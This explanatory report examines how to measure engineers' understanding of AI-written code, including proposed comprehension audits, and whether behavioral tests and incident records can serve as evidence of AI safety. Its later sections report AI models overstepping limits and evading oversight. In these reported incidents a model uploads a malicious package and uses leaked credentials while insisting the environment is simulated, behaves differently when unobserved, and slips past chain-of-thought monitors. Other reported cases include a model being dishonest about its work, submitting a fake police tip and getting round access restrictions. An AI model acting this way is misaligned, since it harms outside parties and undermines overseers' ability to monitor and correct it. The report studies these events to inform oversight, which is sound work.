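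A simple alternative is to ask people whether the work feels like theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code either with ChatGPT or without AI. On average, those without AI considered 81% of their submitted code their own, compared with 45% for those who used ChatGPT. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students on 18 teams that built software with AI agents. Its questionnaire also covers how much of the generated code students read and how well they think they know it.

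Feeling that code is yours is different from understanding it. A student might be able to explain every line of code that she does not consider her own, and an engineer might feel sure about a system that he has misunderstood. Surveys are also least reliable for people who do not realize how little they understand, and these are the people a regulator would most want to find.

### Testing people on code

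*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested understanding directly. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python at least once a week. None knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

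The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the differences may only reflect that more curious people asked more questions.

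Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, criticized the trial because the quiz left out code writing, the skill AI helps with most, and tested skills that the hand-coding group had just practiced. The objection is fair if the trial is used to judge whether AI makes engineers worse at their jobs. It matters less for oversight, since people who supervise AI-written code mostly need to read it and find its faults. The newsletter's other complaint, that the trial measured how much people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial, is more serious for oversight because the leading developers' engineers often work with tools they have known for years.

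The quiz also tested general knowledge of Trio, whereas a regulator would want to know whether people understand what they have just built. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this in *More Code, Less Understanding?* with 69 participants in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, mostly students, along with 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with AI and another without it. The professionals, for example, wrote a program for managing gift ideas and added features to the game Snake, with up to 75 minutes for each.

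After each task, an AI model read the participant's code and wrote questions about it. Some were about where in the code something happened, and others were about how it worked or why the participant had chosen that approach. The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless. Participants had 20 minutes to write their answers and could use their code, but not the internet or an AI assistant. The graders did not know who had used AI.

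The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. But the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. Adjusted for experience, task and the amount of code written, the odds of a correct answer with AI were 0.58 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.91).

This effect is smaller than it sounds. Someone with a 90% chance of answering correctly has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of about 5.2 to 1, or a chance of 84%. The team estimates an average drop of about six percentage points. The result was in the same direction when they used only each person's first task, although that halved the data and made the estimate much less precise.

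The loss was much larger on one task, in which master's students wrote a set of tests for existing software. AI roughly doubled the average share of the task they completed, from 46% to 90%. But students who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for those who did not. Very few students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the result suggests that understanding may suffer most where AI is most useful.

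In a smaller experiment, *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 graduate students added features to an old codebase with and without GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. They worked faster with Copilot and their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not differ. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of six points.

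All three experiments tested people soon after a small task, so they do not show what someone knows about months of work by dozens of agents. Participants also stayed closely involved when they used AI assistants. The effect might be larger when agents' work is harder to follow, although experienced staff may be better at knowing which parts they need to understand.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues considered interviewing all 24 participants but calculated that ten-minute interviews with two interviewers would take four hours in all. Having AI write the questions made individual tests practical, and a company could do the same every week for a sample of its engineers' changes. In a written test, though, nobody follows up on a vague or suspiciously polished answer.

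### How much understanding is enough?

A test also needs a pass mark, and the experiments do not supply one. Nobody knows whether an engineer who can answer 87.5% of the questions about a program understands it well enough to be responsible for it. A 2026 position paper by Lin and colleagues proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold," a minimum level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the proposal, organizations would regularly test people without AI assistance and take corrective action if they fell below the threshold.

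The idea is plausible, but a company cannot tell from it where the threshold lies. The threshold may differ for every system, and one gap in understanding can matter more than ten others if it concerns the code that shuts a model down. Bodkin and colleagues agree with the principle but leave the threshold to expert examiners, who weigh each gap by its importance.

### The comprehension audit

The comprehension audit examines one "contribution" at a time, meaning a piece of work with a single purpose, such as an experiment or a new dataset. One contribution might include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much AI did.

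Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs such as a falling comment rate. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, so its members have little time to cram.

The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the contribution, because the audit is meant to test what they understood when they approved it. Each person need not know everything, but somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about every important aspect.

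The required depth of understanding depends on the subject. The questions in this table are invented examples for a team that has added documents to a model's training data.

| Required depth | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process that led to it | What does the filter do with a damaged file? |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | What did the trial runs measure, and did anything look odd? |
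| No more than is normal in the industry | The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior | None |

The audit does not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, so a regulator would be wrong to conclude from a pass that the company understands its model.

A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine, even with minor gaps. It gets a conditional pass if its understanding falls short only in a noncritical part, or if the person who understood something important has left and a successor needs time to learn it. It fails if it shows a significant lack of understanding in even one important area. A failure stops the work and any releases that depend on it.

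Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which they drafted with Claude. In one, a team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

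This example shows why follow-up questions matter, since a written test might have stopped at the leader's confident answer. Bodkin and colleagues also use it to argue that every process metric can look good while understanding fades. The example partly undercuts that argument, because the auditors picked this team after its output had tripled while review comments per line fell.

In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test, and reports the second result without finding out what went wrong with the first. When questioned, he lists possible causes but admits that he cannot justify discarding the first run. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and where it falls short. The audit deliberately separates understanding from good judgment. This keeps the grade clear and gives people less reason to hide mistakes,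 but a team can pass with work that is wrong.

Two auditors could easily grade the same engineer differently. Bodkin and colleagues described their grading criteria as immature when they published the proposal in October 2026, and nobody had piloted the audits by then. They suggest a three-month pilot at a leading developer, with two auditors and at least 22 audits. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, and the pilot would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's, not counting the auditors' initial training.

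If a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding one. At 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance, but at 5% they have only a 58% chance. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single team that has lost track of something critical.

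The calculation also assumes that an audit always recognizes a team that does not understand its work, which nobody has shown. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps could mean that staff understood their work or that the audit could not detect ignorance. One way to find out which would be to audit a few capable engineers on contributions they had no part in, without telling the auditors. If those engineers passed after a day's preparation, the audit would be measuring how well people can improvise.

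The measures run from the least direct to the most direct roughly as follows.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI leads (Anthropic) | How much work people have handed over | Whether anyone understands the result |
| Agent use and spending (OpenAI) | How heavily researchers rely on agents | What researchers know about the agents' work |
| Human intervention rate (OpenAI) | How often people step in | Whether they knew why the agent had gone wrong |
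| Researchers' division of time (Chan and colleagues) | Hours available for checking | How carefully people used them |
| Review rate | Whether a colleague approved a change | Approvals without reading |
| Review comments per thousand lines | Visible attention to code | Silent reading, and how much attention the code needed |
| Specification, interaction depth and inspection | Engagement with agents during the work | Whether people understood the answers and the output |
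| Documentation | Whether an accurate explanation exists | Whether anyone on the team could give it |
| Surveys of ownership and knowledge | How people see their own part in the work | Misunderstandings they do not know about |
| Written test on a tool or concept | Knowledge needed to read and debug code | Understanding of the team's own system |
| Written test on a person's own code | What the code does and why its author chose it | Vague or rehearsed answers that need a follow-up |
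| Comprehension audit | A team's unaided understanding of its design, code and process | Causes of the model's behavior, errors of judgment, and all the work nobody audits |

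## Does measured understanding predict fewer failures?

A comprehension metric has to pass the same tests as any other process indicator: there must be a plausible route from a bad score to harm, evidence that teams with better scores have fewer failures, and reason to think the metric will stay accurate once people benefit from scoring well. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand their agents' work. Most of the evidence therefore comes from code review in ordinary software projects.

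### From a misunderstood script to a flawed model

Suppose a company uses a fixed list of questions to test whether its models refuse dangerous requests. A team is adding documents to the training data, and an agent writes a script to remove any that contain those questions, because a model trained on the questions could memorize the right answers. The script lets damaged files through without checking them. Nobody on the team knows this, and the automated tests pass because none of them includes a damaged file. Many of the questions end up in the training data, the model refuses them all, and the company concludes that the model is safer than it is.

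Someone who knew how the script handled damaged files could have prevented this before training. Catching the flaw afterwards would be much harder, partly because it made the results look good. Researchers tend to investigate disappointing results but may accept welcome ones without asking why they are so good.

The link from understanding to fewer failures is plausible, but it can break at several points. People can recognize a risk and accept it anyway. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, some participants under pressure to deliver had accepted code they knew they did not understand. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." The engineer in Bodkin and colleagues' fictional audit who reported only his second benchmark run is a similar case.

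Work can be sound even when nobody understands it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed changes that five AI coding agents made to popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. An earlier study they cite found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' changes. Yet among the 4,505 merged changes they could follow for 30 days, they confirmed a later fix for only 4.5%. The true share of faulty changes is higher, because this figure includes only faults noticed within a month. But most of the changes probably worked, whether or not anyone had read them closely.

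Failures can also begin in training, even when the code has no mistakes. An audit that does not require engineers to explain a model's behavior is unlikely to predict these failures.

Understanding may matter as much after a failure as before it, because someone has to find the cause. Some participants in the study of agent builders handed bugs back to coding agents and confirmed the fix with regression tests, which check that existing features still work. This is a reasonable way to fix a broken login page, but it would not help with the script for filtering documents, because no test failed.

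### Code review and released defects

Bodkin and colleagues argue that code review can serve as an attention proxy, citing a 2014 study by Shane McIntosh and others of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes the study as finding that poorly reviewed code in these projects had more defects after release. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) similarly reports, from other research, that released defects were less likely when more people took part in reviews, and when the reviewers had more experience and knew the project better. Knowledge of the project is the closest of these factors to comprehension.

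McIntosh's result has not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis using Qt data that McIntosh gave them, then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. Their models explained 62% of the variation in post-release defects between components in one version of Qt and 66% in the next. Without the code review measures, the models still explained 61% and 64%.

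The review measures that seemed to matter also changed from release to release and depended on which other variables the team kept in the model. The team discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones, such as a component's size.

Past defects, size and authorship predicted new defects much more reliably. Krutauz and colleagues also found that changes approved without discussion tended to be in files with many past defects. A regulator who saw little discussion and many defects in the same component might therefore blame the reviewers for a problem that existed before their review.

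*Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,000 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects for bugs that had escaped review. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Comments may still help, because reviewers probably comment most on the riskiest code, and their comments may have made it about as safe as the rest.

The same study found that files listed later in a pull request had more escaped bugs. Reviewers usually see files in whatever order the software lists them, so a file's position probably has little to do with its risk. The more likely explanation is that reviewers pay less attention as they go down the list. If so, attention does prevent bugs, but the number of comments is a poor measure of it.

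These findings weaken the case for treating comments per thousand lines as a sign of safety. They are weaker evidence against treating comprehension as one, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, and pointing out a misspelled variable name does not require understanding the rest of the change.

### Twice the output, no more reverts

The strongest evidence that less human attention need not mean more failures comes from a study of one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it was labeling about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

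Review changed greatly over the same period.

| Share of changes with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the lost review had been catching many serious faults, engineers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same code repository. He et al. treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

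However, they do not show that quality held steady. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no records from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones. They also point out that the share of reverts can fall just because there are more changes, and that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

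Reverts are an especially poor measure of the harm that matters in AI development. An engineer reverts a change after noticing a failure, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it rather than repair it. A change that breaks a login page is easy to notice and undo. But if a script lets test questions into the training data, nothing crashes and the model's safety score goes up. Reverting the script after training would not undo their effect on the model.

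Noticing a failure also takes some understanding. A team that no longer understands its system might revert fewer changes because it doesn't recognize when something is wrong, so a low revert rate could be a sign of poor understanding.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, cites figures from Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Incidents per pull request tripled, and the share of pull requests merged without any review rose sharply. This association across many companies does not show that skipping review caused the incidents, but it is a reason not to generalize from the revert rate at one company.

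Studies that compare AI-written with human-written code do not resolve the question either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes made in the same projects over the same period and found that the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used an algorithm to trace bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced a bug. Neither study measured how well anyone understood the changes.

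Measures of a change's size help set a standard for a comprehension metric. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits (saved steps) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents and found that the agents whose code had more quality problems were mostly the ones that made larger changes. Because commits and lines are easy to count, a metric that takes an expert's time should provide information that those counts do not.

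### Finding planted faults

A seeded-fault test plants known faults in code and measures how many of them people find. This is faster than waiting for real defects, and the total number of planted faults is known. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports one such test with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers.

Each participant wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in the participants' two programs and in a finished program for the third task, for example by reversing a condition or adding one to a number. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to search for faults.

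| Program | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault | Share of marked faults that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 42 seconds | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds | 12.7% |

The comparison supports the idea that people who have worked closely on code are better at catching faults in it. But the test partly measures memory. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten programs by remembering the original code, compared with 34% in the programs they had written with AI. In real work, a fault is usually there from the start, so remembering the original code would not help its author notice the fault.

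Oertel and colleagues measure comprehension by success at finding faults, so the table cannot also show that comprehension helps people find faults. But participants also rated their understanding of their own two programs from 1 to 5 before the search began, which provides a separate measure. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault.

This is the most direct evidence that a comprehension metric can predict how well people catch mistakes, but it is not strong. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%. Most participants gave themselves the top rating, and none had anything to gain by exaggerating. The programs were also tiny compared with an AI developer's training code.

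### What a failed audit is worth

If better evidence showed that a comprehension audit was moderately good at identifying defective work, its value to a regulator would depend on how often teams failed it on sound work as well as on defective work. In a hypothetical example, 10% of changes contain a serious defect, and teams fail the audit on 40% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones.

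The 10% figure is plausible. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser introduced a bug despite testing and review, though presumably most of those bugs were not serious.

Out of 1,000 changes, the results would be as follows.

| Audit result | Defective changes | Sound changes | Total | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 40 | 180 | 220 | 18% |
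| Pass | 60 | 720 | 780 | 8% |
| All changes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last column is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines how common defects are with how often the audit fails each kind of work:

P(defect | fail) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 18%

A change that fails the audit is therefore nearly twice as likely to be defective as the average change, but more than four out of five changes that fail are sound. A pass gives little reassurance, because 60 of the 100 defective changes pass. A regulator would be wrong to treat either result as settling whether the work is sound.

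The regulator could use the result to decide which changes to inspect. If inspectors had time to examine 220 changes thoroughly, those would include 40 defective ones if they chose changes that failed the audit, and about 22 if they chose at random. That is a real gain, but each audit takes roughly 45 hours of auditors' time, by Bodkin and colleagues' estimate for their pilot. If an expert could spend those 45 hours searching the change itself and find more than 40% of its serious defects, searching every sampled change would catch more than the audit flags, probably with fewer false alarms.

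The best reply is that an audit can reveal something about work that nobody examined. A bug in one script may be an isolated mistake, but a team that cannot explain the script probably cannot explain its other work. Auditors also have to study the code to prepare their questions, so they could look for defects at the same time.

The example also shows the most that a comprehension requirement could achieve. Suppose the whole difference between 18% and 8% is due to understanding preventing defects, and every failing team learns its work well enough to lower its risk to 8%. The 220 failed changes would then contain about 17 defects instead of 40, and the total would fall from 100 to 77, leaving more than three-quarters of the defects in place. The reduction would be smaller still if difficult work is both harder to understand and more likely to go wrong, because teaching the team would not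 make the work easier.

These results depend on the assumptions. If only 1% of changes contained a serious defect, about 2% of the changes that failed the audit would contain one. An audit that failed 60% of defective changes and 5% of sound ones would be far more useful, since at the original 10% defect rate, more than half of the changes it failed would be defective. Nobody has the data to say which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

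### Studies that would supply the missing figures

One approach is to compare audit grades with the defects found later. Chan and colleagues propose a type of review that could supply the defect data. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how staff monitored a training run. For each item, it would record the type of human review, how much AI helped with that review, and which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. Adding a comprehension grade would show whether the work that people understood best had the fewest defects.

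The pilot planned by Bodkin and colleagues would test whether attention proxies predict gaps in understanding, but not whether those gaps predict defects. It would also be too small to show whether they do. With the invented figures above, its 22 audits would include about two defective changes. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between passing and failing teams at the usual significance level would require roughly 420 audits, which would take four years at the pilot's pace of about two a week.

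A company could shorten this by giving engineers brief written tests on thousands of changes, storing the answers, and grading only those for changes that later failed and for a matched sample that did not. The tests would be less thorough than an audit but practical to give in large numbers. Whoever looked for defects should not know the grades, and the analysis would have to account for each change's size and the past defects in the code it touched. If the grades did not help predict failures beyond those two factors, the regulator could send inspectors to large changes and code with many past defects without testing anybody.

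Some defects would still go undetected. Chan and colleagues note that a flaw in a scientific paper may be discovered only long after publication, and that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Companies might also define defects differently, and they have reason to keep the results private.

Seeded-fault tests would be quicker because the researchers know where the faults are. Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, then measures how often the company's oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the proposal emphasizes automated oversight more than people's understanding, but a company could use the same setting to test people. It would first measure each team's comprehension, then plant faults in work the team was about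 to approve and see whether the teams with the best scores found the most faults.

If high-scoring teams caught 60% of the faults and low-scoring teams 40%, about 100 planted faults in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The planted faults would have to resemble the ones that matter. A reader can spot a reversed condition by following the code line by line, but has to know what a filter is for to recognize that it must not let damaged files through. Bugs that caused past incidents would be a good source.

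Incidents offer a further test. Programmers have long estimated a project's "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would cripple it, usually from who wrote the code. Wheeler argues that authorship stopped being a guide to understanding once people began merging code that agents had written, and predicts that teams with a high truck factor but low measured comprehension will struggle to resolve incidents. A company with incident records and a comprehension test could check this without planting anything.

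All of these studies would measure comprehension before anyone's work depended on the score, and the link between scores and failures could weaken once it did. At the company that doubled its output, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. Under a rule requiring human approval for every change, those approvals would have counted as compliance. Oral examinations are harder to pass with so little effort, but teams can still learn what examiners tend to ask. A regulator who adopted the audit would need to repeat the seeded-fault tests every year or so to check whether teams with better grades still caught more of the planted faults.

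## Can tests and incident records of AI behavior replace process evidence?

Checking comprehension scores against failures every year would take a lot of work, so a regulator might reasonably prefer to skip the scores and judge AI developers by how their systems behave, using test results, monitoring records and incidents.

### The case that comprehension is a distraction

AI systems harm people through what they do. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the patients face the same harm whether or not its engineers can explain its training code. A regulator can test for this behavior directly by having testers make thousands of such requests and counting how often the model complies. Coglianese and Lazer's framework generally favors limits on results wherever officials can measure them.

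A comprehension audit also leaves out the causes of a model's behavior. Even specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, now have less ambitious goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models completely, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A rule about human understanding may therefore end up testing people on the code around the model because they can learn that part.

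AI reviewers may also find more than people do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases where a model had broken into real computer systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed them all. At five minutes per record, that review would have taken about 380 people a year. Chan and colleagues think automated oversight tools could be more effective than people, or at least cheaper.

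They also offer an analogy with programming languages. Programmers who write in a modern language do not read the machine instructions that a compiler translates their code into. Giving up that detail has let them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. On this view, people will stop reading agents' code for the same good reason.

The analogy is good, but it depends on compilers being reliable. A compiler follows the rules of the language, and Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare. An AI agent has to interpret loosely worded requests, and it may get them wrong in ways that its output does not reveal. People could sensibly stop reading agents' code if the evidence that agents behave as intended were as good as the evidence for compilers, so the case against comprehension depends on the quality of that behavioral evidence.

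### The model that OpenAI did not release

Test results can be strong enough to stop a product launch. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI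 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI did not need to know why the model had become less honest in order to decide against releasing it. Its engineers might well have passed a comprehension audit on every part of the training code, since they would not have had to explain the dishonesty.

Behavioral evidence changed other decisions that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model. The company expanded safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

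A regulator could not simply copy this. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing, and no law required it to act on the result. The two failings were also easy to detect with tests, because they presumably occurred often and OpenAI could compare the results with the previous model's scores.

### When a model concludes that it is in a test

Test results are less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Selsam worries that a model will behave well only while people are watching. In the best-documented recent case, a model instead treated the real world as a test.

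In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

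Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the events leading up to them were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that justified continuing.

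Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure overstates the danger if they would act more carefully on a real network, but it could be about right if they would also write that a real network was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the simulation, and more runs of the same exercise would not show how the models would act on a real network.

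Mythos 5 also showed a sign of the problem Selsam describes. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Developers can look for such differences by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is one of the main ways to check test results. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that follows safety restrictions more often than its predecessor in tests and is also harder to monitor. It has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, and under adversarial conditions it can sometimes evade monitors for misbehavior.

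### How many clean tests are enough?

Even a model that behaves the same in tests as in real use may fail too rarely for tests to show it. How rarely depends on the number of tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

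(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first row uses the size of a real test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. A failure that happens a fifth of the time is hard to miss in 43 runs, but one that happens once in 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of appearing.

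Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If each decision were a trial, even a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about 1,000 failures a month.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer runs three million tests that are small variations on 100 scenarios, and the model does much the same thing in every version of a scenario, the developer learns about as much as it would from 100 trials, which supports a bound of only about 3%. Long tasks are also slow to test. The runs that led to Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and three million 10-hour runs would take 30 million hours of agent time. And if a model can recognize tests, running more of them does not help.

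Monitoring real use partly avoids this problem, because the trials are numerous and realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety report for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's monitoring, which found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses.

But that figure counts only the dishonesty that the monitor detected. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its cybersecurity incidents, the monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

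The rule of three also applies to process evidence. Even if a developer's teams passed all 22 audits in Bodkin and colleagues' pilot, as much as 14% of its work could still fail one.

### Failures that nobody noticed for months

Incident records at least describe real events, but they can arrive late. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was carrying out tasks it had made up on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved killing, and the model filled in the form as though it were a possible witness. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police didn't know about it until the company told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

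The fake murder tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Any count of incidents made during those months would have left out the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case and several others. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic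 has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

One of the four hacking incidents took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records but missed the incident because it left out a set of exercises that also turned out to have internet access. The company found the omitted exercises in August, while gathering records for outside investigators.

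A developer can also find an incident and misinterpret it. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, after more analysis, it considered the models misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. A regulator counting incidents by cause from the July description would have misclassified all three.

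Anthropic got no warning from its pre-release tests either. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

Better knowledge of the exercises might have prevented these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone was responsible for knowing whether they were cut off, and an examiner could have asked that person how they knew. An examiner could also have asked the team behind the Philadelphia test what the model would do on a page with a form. The model's instructions barred logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

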